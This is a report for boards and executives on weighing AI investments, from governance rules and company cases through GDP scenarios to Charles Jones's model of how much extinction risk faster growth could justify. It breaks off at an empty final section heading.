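# How boards and executives can judge AI projects between great benefit and catastrophic risk

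## What boards decide about AI and what makes it hard

Companies invest in artificial intelligence (AI) projects that range from sorting invoices to training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The claimed benefits of the most ambitious projects include ending most disease, and the claimed harms include human extinction. The largest investment decisions go to a company's board of directors, whom shareholders elect to oversee the company. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the biggest commitments but does not run the company day to day. Many directors feel unready to make these decisions. According to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), 71% of them name AI as the capability their board most needs to strengthen.

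### The board's job and the managers' job

Under the OECD's international standard for corporate governance, a board guides strategy, monitors management, oversees large investments and the sale of businesses, and chooses the chief executive. It also sets the company's risk appetite, which is the kind and amount of risk the company may take. Within those limits, managers propose projects, hire engineers, run tests and report back to the board.

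Each company writes its own rules for which decisions reach its directors. Britain's corporate governance code calls for a formal schedule of decisions that only the whole board may take, as the Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board* explains. For example, under Future plc's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025), the London-listed publisher's directors must approve any financial commitment above £2 million, any new product that managers expect to lose more than £750,000 before tax in its first twelve months, and any decision to close a material part of the business.

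A list like Future's catches some AI decisions and misses others. Large funding decisions reach the board, as do decisions to shut a business down. But every number in the list measures the company's own money. If managers wanted to add a £200,000 chatbot to an existing website to talk to teenagers about their health, the project would cross none of the financial thresholds. Future's directors could still ask about it under their general responsibility for sound risk management, but no figure on the list would oblige a manager to bring it to them.

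Managers tend to decide whether to release a product and how to limit what it may do, unless the board has reserved those decisions. PwC likewise advises that managers determine when a person must approve or override an AI system, and that directors check that they have done so. PwC also warns that many AI costs rise with use, so a project can end up costing much more than the board expected when approving it.

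For the most advanced models, European rules give the board a larger role. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under EU law. A developer that signs commits to a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each level requires. It can meet the code's requirement for clear responsibilities by giving oversight to a board committee or similar independent body, making the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates, and having an executive with no responsibility for that work monitor those risks. The developer must also explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

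Outside that small group of developers, the line is less clear. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, reported in July 2026 that boards were still asking where their oversight ends and management's responsibility begins. The law does set a minimum, called the duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that reports the company's main risks to them, and they must act on its warnings.

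Directors also get their information from people with a stake in the decision. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) describes a survey in which half of the chief executives think their job stability depends on integrating AI successfully in 2026. Among the other respondents, more than half think the chief executive or the board should resign if the company loses market share because of a poor AI strategy. These findings are about opinions, not how boards behave, but both kinds of pressure favour going ahead.

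### Own projects, rivals' projects and harm to outsiders

*The dual challenge of AI* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, separates project risk, which a company creates through its own AI work, from enterprise risk, which comes from what everyone else does with AI. Its example is the American burger chain Wendy's. The project risks are that Wendy's AI assistant for drive-through orders might mishear customers or break down at lunchtime. An enterprise risk comes from Mangal, a German kebab chain that plans restaurants in which robotic arms cook and plate the food. If Mangal's costs fall far enough, Wendy's prices could become uncompetitive even if its ordering assistant works perfectly.

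The American property company Zillow shows how large the losses from an AI project can be. It used an algorithm to value homes, bought them quickly and resold them. According to *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), in 2021 the business left Zillow with a stock of homes for which it had overpaid, roughly $500 million in losses and a 25% cut in its workforce. That November, the board decided to close the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said in the Zillow Group (2021) announcement that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The housing market was cooling at the time, so the algorithm was not the only cause of the losses.

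Chegg, which sold students step-by-step homework answers for about $15 to $20 a month, faced the other danger when free chatbots began to give similar answers. The company's value fell from $14.7 billion in 2021 to just over $100 million by April 2026, according to Financial Express' *From $14.7 billion to almost zero*. Chegg launched its own AI assistant with OpenAI as partner, but users saw little in it that they could not get free elsewhere. The 2021 peak was a pandemic high, and some of the fall would probably have come anyway. Still, when Chegg cut 45% of its staff in October 2025, it cited the "new realities of AI" and a sharp drop in visitors from Google, as Lutz (2025) reported in *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*.

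A board that reviewed only its own AI projects would have seen Zillow's trouble coming but missed Chegg's. Only 23% of boards have assessed how AI might disrupt their company, according to *Director Essentials*, a guide from NACD, an American association of directors. Fear of rivals can also go beyond what the evidence supports. Software companies lost nearly $1 trillion in market value in February 2026 after the AI developer Anthropic released add-ons that automate office tasks, according to Aaj News' *Software companies fight back against fears that AI will kill them*. Oracle's Mike Sicilia answered that such tools would threaten his company only if it were not adopting them. A director could not tell from share prices alone which side was right.

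IMD's definitions of project risk and enterprise risk both leave out external harm, the harm a product may do to people outside the company. Families sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits moved part of the alleged harm into the company's accounts, but only afterward. Until someone sues or a regulator imposes a fine, external harm can be missing from every financial report a board receives.

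Under the OECD standard, directors should act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders while "taking into account the interests of stakeholders", a group that includes affected communities. The directors decide how much weight those interests deserve when they conflict with profit.

### Two meanings of "existential"

In business writing, "existential threat" usually means a threat that could end the company. IMD and Chief Executive's *The CEOs Thinking Bigger With AI* both use the phrase that way. In the latter, Michael Weening, head of the broadband software company Calix, says he spent $100 million on AI because "if we didn't do this, we'd get run over".

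Researchers who study the dangers of AI mean something else by existential risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects also counts. Chin treats existential risk as the extreme end of catastrophic risk, which the paper says begins at harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Other authors and laws set different thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the term is unclear unless the threshold is stated.

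Mixing the two meanings can make directors think they agree when they don't. At a drug company's board meeting, for example, one director might warn that AI is an existential risk, thinking of cheaper rivals, and another might agree, thinking of engineered pandemics. The minutes would record that the board was unanimous, but the first director would then vote to speed up the company's AI work and the second would vote to halt it.

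The confusion can also distort risk scores. Suppose a company scores each risk from one to five by the damage to itself. Bankruptcy and extinction both get a five, because the scale stops there. A one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy then looks a thousand times worse than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction. Yet with about eight billion people alive, that chance of extinction amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born.

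A developer may reply that the two meanings are connected because if a careful company goes bankrupt, a careless one will build the same system. That could be true, but it is a claim about what rivals would do, and a board should ask for evidence of it rather than accept it because the same word is used for both meanings.

### Weighing the outcomes in numbers

Expected value is the average result of a decision, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of earning £50 million and a 90% chance of losing £3 million has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 3, or a gain of £2.3 million, even though it will probably fail. A company that can afford many such projects should often take them on.

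Tail risk is the part of that sum that comes from outcomes that are unlikely but so severe that they can dominate the decision. Suppose a project will either earn £10 million or, with a probability of one in 1,000, cause £20 billion of damage. On average it loses about £10 million. If the probability is one in 10,000, it gains about £8 million. The project breaks even at roughly one in 2,000, but a probability that small is very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the true figure is below one in 2,000, testers would need about 6,000 independent trials without a disaster, under conditions that match real use. For a harm that has never happened, the probability a director is given will usually be somebody's judgement.

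A mistake costs more when the decision cannot be reversed, because the damage continues. Suppose a company can sell access to a model on its own servers for a gain of £10 million, or release the model for download for a gain of £12 million. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that causes £5 million of harm a month. The company can switch off its own servers after a month, so the flaw costs £0.5 million on average and the expected value is £9.5 million. It cannot recall downloaded copies. If they stay in use for two years, the flaw costs £120 million when it occurs, or £12 million on average, which cancels the whole gain. Ordinary purchases can also be hard to reverse. BCG's *Five things boards need to get right with AI* (2026) describes choices of AI partners and systems as "difficult to unwind" and says they often outlast the managers who made them.

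A project can be profitable for a company but a net loss for everyone together if the company doesn't bear the full cost of the harm it does to others. Suppose delivery robots save a company £5 million a year and injure pedestrians at a cost of £8 million, of which the courts make the company pay £2 million. The company gains £3 million, but everyone together, including the company, loses £3 million. Chin draws the boundary between internal and external harm around everyone directly involved in the chain of activity, and so labels the harm from AI-assisted biological weapons "internalized". The company itself is a more useful boundary for a board, since the victims of such a weapon would not be its employees or shareholders.

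### Five questions for placing a project

The following questions, written for this report, help judge where a project falls between great benefit and catastrophe. No law or standard prescribes them as a set. The later cases provide facts for answering them.

1. How large is the benefit, and who receives it? A saving for shareholders and a cheaper medicine for the public are different claims. At the far end is an existential benefit, one large enough to change humanity's long-run prospects. Claims of ordinary gains need checking as well: 56% of chief executives in a global PwC survey said their companies had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI.

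2. What is the worst plausible harm, and who bears it? "Plausible" asks for a chain of events that someone can describe step by step. The answer should name the people who would be hurt, and "existential" is not an answer until the speaker says whose existence is at stake.

3. How likely is that harm, and how good is the evidence for the estimate? A figure from thousands of past cases deserves more trust than the same figure from a panel of experts. Without a record, a range is more honest than a point.

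4. Can anyone undo the harm? Money can compensate for a wrong invoice. It cannot bring back a life, and a company cannot recall a file that strangers have copied.

5. Who can stop the project, and what do they know? A committee with the power to halt a release needs to see the test results before the release, preferably from someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

Zillow's home-buying business was near the ordinary end of the scale. Its benefit went to the company and to sellers who wanted a quick sale. The worst harm was a large loss for shareholders and the loss of a quarter of the staff's jobs. The probability was hard to estimate, as Barton conceded, but the company could sell the houses, and the directors, who had the power to close the business, could see its losses in the accounts. Character.AI's chatbot may well have looked safer on the company's books, because it didn't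 require holding houses that could lose value. But the families allege harm to children that no one could reverse, and a board that relied on the accounts would have learned of it from a lawsuit.

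## The Dallas Fed chart: economic scenarios from steady growth to extinction

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional branch of the American central bank, put steady growth, the end of scarcity and human extinction on a single chart. The chart, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, shows American gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything the country produces in a year divided by its population. From 1870 to 2024, GDP per person grew by about 1.9% a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the arrival of computers.

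### Four lines to 2050

Wynne and Derr extended the chart to 2050 with four scenarios. An orange line continues the old trend. A green line shows AI adding 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years. A red line shows a benign "singularity", which would be an existential benefit: AI surpasses human intelligence, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. A purple line shows a singularity in which hostile machines cause human extinction and GDP falls to zero.

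The green line stays close to the orange one. With the boost, income per person grows 2.2% a year instead of 1.9%, so after ten years people are about 3% richer than on the old trend ((1.022/1.019)^10 ≈ 1.03). Growth then returns to 1.9% and the gap stays at 3%. American GDP per person was roughly $85,000 in 2024. On the old trend it would reach about $139,000 by 2050, not counting inflation, and the boost would add about $4,000. Wynne and Derr describe the difference as "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

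The 0.3 points come from the bottom of a range by Goldman Sachs economists, which runs up to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. By the same arithmetic, income would be about 16% above trend at the median and 34% above at the top. The chart shows nothing between a 3% gain and a line that rises without limit, and much of the serious disagreement among economists is about outcomes in that gap.

Wynne and Derr, who wrote in their own names and not the bank's, saw little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either singularity line. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, objected to showing the lines at all, pointing out that neither comes from "a model, a regression, or even a spreadsheet" and arguing that a central bank gives such stories unearned authority.

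The criticism is fair as far as forecasting goes, because nobody can check why the red line turns upward when it does, or what would make it turn later. But the lack of a model is not evidence that the outcome is impossible. The record since 1870 contains no machine more intelligent than people, so it is weak evidence about what would follow from one. A board can use the two lines as names for outcomes it has heard about, but it can't read a date or a probability from them.

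### How automated work becomes GDP, wages and unemployment

A scenario is more useful when a reader can trace each result to an assumption. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built three such scenarios, running to 2030, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026.

In the model, the economy consists of a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, that either workers or capital (machines, buildings and computers) can perform. The model assumes that AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers. Electricians, cooks and drivers are among the workers outside this group.

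The calculation starts with productivity. In the middle scenario, AI can help with 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40% of those, so it is used in 12% of all work. Each use lowers the cost of that work by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, which lets the same inputs produce 57% more. Since wages make up 60% of national income, productivity across the whole economy rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%.

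GDP rises by more than that, 8.3%, mostly because companies also invest. Moving a task from staff to software requires computing equipment, and by 2030 the stock of capital is about 14% larger than it would be without AI.

When AI takes over a task completely, the money that used to pay workers for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small. New tasks for people offset part of workers' loss. In the middle scenario, one new task appears for every four that AI takes over.

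Unemployment comes from slow adjustment. If pay in cognitive jobs fell at once to match lower demand, employers would keep most of their staff at lower wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay closes only half the gap to that lower level each year, so employers lay people off. Demand for workers in other occupations grows, but moving into them takes time, as when a software engineer retrains as an electrician. Unemployment rises by the number of people cognitive occupations let go, minus the number other occupations hire.

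The first four rows of the table give the main assumptions of Korinek and colleagues, and the rows below give their results for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI-performed work with no worker involved | 50% | 75% | 90% |
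| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
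| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest gain equals about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial case, growth in the final year is faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme case has no precedent. In it, total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the additional GDP goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

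Anthropic sells AI models, so it gains when businesses expect a lot from AI. The authors also based some of their starting values on data about how people use its Claude model, and used Claude as a research and writing assistant. But the modest case is only slightly above an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who is sceptical of large gains, and a scenario in which nearly one in five office workers is unemployed would be an odd way to promote AI. The more important limit is that the 2030 values are assumptions. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios and call none of them a prediction. Anyone can change the inputs in an online version.

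They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and fed the answers into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial case, but it is based on opinion. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it.

### Barr's three futures and the gains so far

Korinek and colleagues leave out financial crises, and AI keeps improving in all three of their scenarios. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described three futures for workers and allowed for the possibility that AI fails in his 17 February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026).

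If businesses adopt AI gradually, some occupations shrink and others appear, unemployment may rise for a while, and most people retrain or find new work as real wages grow. If capabilities and adoption advance very quickly, AI agents replace many professional and service workers, start-ups built around AI drive out older companies, and a large share of the population can no longer find work even though the economy is much richer. Barr called this a "jobless boom". If progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or money, AI becomes a common office tool like email, and the main danger is to lenders rather than workers. Barr cited one estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and compared the risk to the financial stress that followed the building of America's railways.

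Barr judged that research at the time best fit gradual adoption, without ruling out the other scenarios. One study Barr cited estimated that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or 3% to 9% in total.

Evidence published since then is mixed, partly because "AI growth" can refer to two different effects. One is the demand that companies add today by building data centres, whether or not anyone uses the computers well. The other is higher productivity, which comes only when people produce more with the same effort.

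AI spending has added less to demand than headlines suggested. In February 2026, the Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reported that economists' estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from zero to 92%. They disagreed mostly about imports, because America buys much of its computing equipment from Asia and GDP counts only domestic production. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model and assumed that 75% of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad. He estimated that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose. If the boom and the share gains both disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter point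 the year after. Furman stresses that this is one model and that other methods might give different answers.

Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". Others who looked directly for them reached similar conclusions. Output per hour in the United States has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. Syverson also found that productivity growth had sped up more in industries using more AI, though the pattern was too weak to rule out chance. The pattern became much stronger without retail, where productivity had improved a great deal with little AI, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient industry is not sound statistics.

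Federal Reserve staff also think that the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. In a survey of 6,000 managers in four countries, described in Axios' *Fed governor Barr*, more than 90% had seen no effect from AI on employment, and a similar share had seen no change in productivity. The managers expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

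Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, and reads a large upward revision of the official figures in early 2026 as the first sign of AI in the national data. The rest of the evidence supports the more cautious view that AI may have begun to raise productivity, but by too little to distinguish from other causes.

Weak productivity figures are not conclusive, because of an effect called the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology spends heavily on training staff and redesigning its work. Accountants record the cost but not the lasting value, so productivity looks worse than it is at first and better than it is later. Syverson and two co-authors found that with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade. The argument is sound for an economy but dangerous in a boardroom, because a manager can use it to excuse any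 project that has not produced returns. Directors can guard against this by agreeing in advance what result would count as failure, and by what date.

### The assumptions that separate stability from disruption

The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI will take on and whether it will replace people or assist them. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that the tasks AI models were meant for could hardly add up to very large gains, with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees potential for massive ones. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a cost saving of a given size raises productivity equally whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, but it changes who receives the money. They tried a case in which AI is exactly as capable as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers in 90% of its uses, creates no new tasks and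 arrives when capital is scarce and new jobs are hard to find. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but workers' total income falls, and restoring the pay of cognitive workers would use up 84% of the GDP gain.

Bottlenecks limit how much AI can raise growth. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, explains that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If AI did 30% of the work in making a product instantly and for free, while every other step took as long as before, the same people could make 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times, as much. That is a large gain, but far from a line that rises without limit. Computers have followed this pattern. They are everywhere, yet Jones notes that spending on them fell from about 3% to 2% of GDP over 25 years because their price dropped so quickly.

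Capital can be a bottleneck too. Korinek and colleagues reran their extreme scenario assuming that a 1% rise in the price of renting capital would increase its supply by only 1%, instead of 3%. GDP rose by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage ended 9% below the path without AI. When capital was available without limit at today's price, GDP rose by 43% and the average wage by 30%. So a shortage of chips, power stations or finance could make the same technology lower the average wage instead of raising it.

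Much of the harm to workers depends on speed. Past technologies of this importance raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two, and Syverson judges that the economy absorbed the effects on jobs easily. A rise of 5 to 10 points a year for a few years, which some enthusiasts predict and no economy has ever recorded, might be too fast. A forecast of low unemployment also doesn't rule out a collapse in wages. In the extreme scenario, if pay in cognitive jobs could fall freely, it would drop 42% below its path without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly moved, 24% would be out of work.

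The red line on the Dallas chart is possible only if the last assumption holds. Most technologies give the economy a one-time lift, but one that speeds up research could raise the growth rate itself, because each discovery would help produce the next. Jones describes how that might happen. AI automates most programming, uses that skill to design better algorithms and chips, and eventually supplies billions of virtual research assistants, who help design robots for physical work. But electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not lift growth above its long-run rate of about 2%. Jones thinks this is because new ideas keep getting harder to find, so the economy may need something as large as AI just to stay on trend. Jones has spent a career studying that steady growth but still finds the case for acceleration persuasive over 25 years, though not necessarily over five.

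Carollo and colleagues say AI tools are already speeding up research, citing, for example, the 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. Unlike a proof, however, a new drug needs a factory and a clinical trial. Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, assume that such physical steps hold research back. In their extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of useful ideas by 2030. They leave out some of the ways research could feed back into better AI, and say their figure is probably too low. By design, their model cannot produce a singularity.

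### One investment under two scenarios

A board can test a project against several possible futures without knowing which one will arrive. For example, an invented payroll-processing company has annual revenue of £12 million and a profit of £1 million. It employs 200 clerks at a total cost of £8 million a year. Its managers propose an AI system that would cost £2 million to install and £300,000 a year in fees, and would last four years.

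For the slow scenario, the directors use the productivity gain from Korinek and colleagues' modest case, which is a cut of about 26% in the time a piece of work takes. They assume clerks use the system for half their hours, which saves 13% of the clerical payroll, or £1.04 million a year, and £740,000 after fees. Over four years the company recovers its £2 million and gains about £1 million. If the directors refuse the project, little changes for the company, because rivals' costs have barely changed either.

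For the fast scenario, they take the gain from the extreme case, which cuts the time by about 55%, and assume that clerks use the system for three quarters of their hours. This saves £3.3 million a year, or £3 million after fees. A proposal that included only this saving would look very good, but rivals can buy similar systems, and prices tend to fall when costs fall across an industry. If prices drop by a quarter, the company loses £3 million of revenue a year, which cancels the saving, and it never recovers the £2 million. If the directors refuse the project but still match the lower prices, the company loses the same revenue and saves nothing.

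| Change in profit over four years | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +£1 million | −£2 million |
| Refuse | £0 | −£12 million |

Approving is better in both columns, so on these figures the directors don't need to judge which scenario is likelier. But this depends on how much of the expected saving appears. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured gains lag behind the gains people think they have made. If only half of the expected saving appears in the slow scenario, the project loses £1.1 million and refusing is better there. Approving is then worthwhile only if the fast scenario has more than about a one-in-ten chance. If the owners would close the company rather than run it at a loss, refusing costs them only the £4 million of profit they would otherwise have earned, and the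 required chance rises to about 36%.

The supplier's prices need a separate test. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics warned in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* that if investors stop funding AI companies, those companies will have to charge more. In the slow scenario, with the full saving, an annual fee of £540,000 would wipe out the project's gain. Barr's stalled future could therefore hurt a payroll company through higher fees, even if it has never invested in an AI business.

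Directors could also use the numbers to improve the proposal. Korinek and colleagues find that their scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so a contract that the company can cancel after a year, with a fee fixed in advance, is worth paying extra for. Directors could watch rivals' prices and the time clerks actually save. For the wider economy, the Federal Reserve (2026) has set out indicators of whether AI's effects are still concentrated in investment or have begun to reach jobs and productivity.

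The table leaves out the clerks' losses. In the fast scenario, the system replaces the hours of about 82 clerks, who would be looking for work at the same time as many other office workers. Apart from redundancy payments, their losses are external harm.

### What GDP scenarios cannot tell a board about a single project

The payroll example needed figures that no national scenario contains: how many hours the system would be used, how quickly rivals would cut prices and what the supplier would charge. National averages can mislead even about a whole industry. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the recent American productivity gains and that AI adoption explains little of the shift, so a strong year for the economy is weak evidence that AI will pay off in payroll processing or in hospitals.

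GDP is also the wrong measure for some decisions. It counts what people buy, so a free service that makes patients healthier may barely affect it, while medical treatment for people injured by a product adds to it. A chatbot that harmed a few hundred teenagers would not visibly change any line on the Dallas Fed chart.

The directors of a company building frontier models face the opposite problem, because their project might affect which line the world follows. The Dallas chart does not connect any particular project to the purple line. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model, and Barr's three futures are about jobs and finance. None of these sources gives a board a usable probability of extinction, or a way to decide how much extra income would justify accepting that risk. Jones has tried to answer the second question with a separate model.

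## Charles Jones's model: how much risk a benefit can justify

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He imagines a planner who decides for all of society and counts everyone's welfare equally. No company or government has that job, but the planner's answer is a useful reference point. If a gamble is bad for society as a whole, a company that takes it gains at other people's expense.

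The model weighs faster growth from AI against the risk that AI kills everyone. In the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumed that AI would raise consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) by 10% a year, compared with about 2% without it. He chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt and tried extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, which he described as "completely made up".

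To compare the two, Jones needs a measure of how well off people are, which economists call utility. More consumption raises utility, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Curvature measures how quickly that added utility shrinks. With higher curvature, people who are already rich gain less from getting richer.

The model also requires a value for a year of life. American policymakers value the remaining life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million. Spread over 40 more years, that is $250,000 a year. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times that amount.

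### A simplified one-shot version

Leaving out time makes the logic easier to see. This version is simpler than either of Jones's models. People consume c0 today. If they accept AI, everyone dies with probability d, and utility is then zero. Otherwise consumption rises once, to c1, and stays there. Accepting is worthwhile if the average result is at least as good as the present:

(1 − d) × u(c1) ≥ u(c0)

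Rearranging gives the highest acceptable risk:

d* = 1 − u(c0) / u(c1)

In this example, today's consumption is 1 and today's utility is 6, to match the value of a year of life. With a curvature of 1, utility at consumption c is 6 + ln(c), so every doubling of consumption adds 0.69. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. The first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so utility never reaches 7 however rich people become. With a curvature of 3, utility is 6.5 − 1/(2c²), which always stays below 6.5.

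| Curvature | Utility today | Utility with ten times the consumption | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | Anything short of certain death |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

For curvatures of 2 and 3, a tenfold rise in consumption brings nearly all the utility that higher consumption can provide, so a promise of unlimited wealth would justify only slightly more risk. For a curvature of 1, the same promise would justify almost any gamble. Jones calls that conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists focus on curvatures above 1.

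Estimates of curvature vary. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) reports that measurements of people's choices put it at around 1.5. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York infers a curvature between about 0.3 and 0.8 from studies of how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise. At 0.5, the one-shot limit for a tenfold rise would be 42%. All these estimates come from ordinary decisions about pay, savings and small risks of death, and nobody knows whether they apply to extinction.

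### Jones's own cut-offs

In the first of Jones's models, the planner can switch AI off. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% annual chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the planner runs AI. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. The planner switches AI off when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the risk is then equivalent to a 10% loss, which equals the gain.

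With a curvature of 1, the planner runs AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a 33% chance of dying out along the way. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss at the start is 12%, more than the gain, and the planner never switches AI on at any of the curvatures Jones tried. The model's answer therefore depends on a difference in annual risk that no one can measure.

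That model's obvious weakness is that growth stops whenever AI is off. A forum post that summarises and extends Jones's work, *'The AI Dilemma'*, instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. With a curvature close to 1, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. With a curvature of 2, the planner no longer runs AI at all.

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and adopting it brings a single, immediate chance of extinction. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting is still worthwhile.

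| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For curvatures of 2 and 3, these limits are lower than in the one-shot version because people who refuse AI still get richer. With a curvature of 2 and unlimited consumption, ordinary growth of 2% a year halves the acceptable risk, from 14.3% to 7.1%. With a curvature of 3, it cuts the acceptable risk by two-thirds. A board that sees a project compared with a world without growth should ask for a comparison that includes normal progress.

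### Why longer lives raise the limit

In the last two columns, Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Nearly all of the jump comes from the longer lives. If AI halved death rates and left growth at 2%, the same formula would still allow a risk of about 26%. Utility from consumption has a ceiling, so extra consumption adds less and less, but an extra year of life adds a full year of utility, and that year is worth more to rich people than to poor ones. Jones describes longer lives and extinction as being "in the same units". If AI carried a 0.3% chance of extinction every year but cut the chance of dying from anything else from 1% to 0.5%, each person's total chance of dying in a given year would fall from 1% to 0.8%, so from a purely personal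 point of view the gamble would make people safer.

The argument depends on the assumption that extinction is no worse than the individual deaths it involves. Jones points out that the model does not distinguish a 10% chance that everyone dies from the certainty that 10% of people die. Many people would think extinction is worse because it also prevents everything that later generations would have done. They should accept less risk than the table allows.

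The risk a benefit can justify also depends on the alternative. The 29% cut-off comes from comparing AI and longer lives with neither. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggested that developers could concentrate on narrow systems, for example for medical research. If such systems could deliver most of the cures without the danger, longer lives would not justify the riskier project. A director who hears that a general-purpose model is worth the risk because it may cure cancer could ask which cures need that model and which could be found with a safer one.

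### How much to spend on reducing the risk

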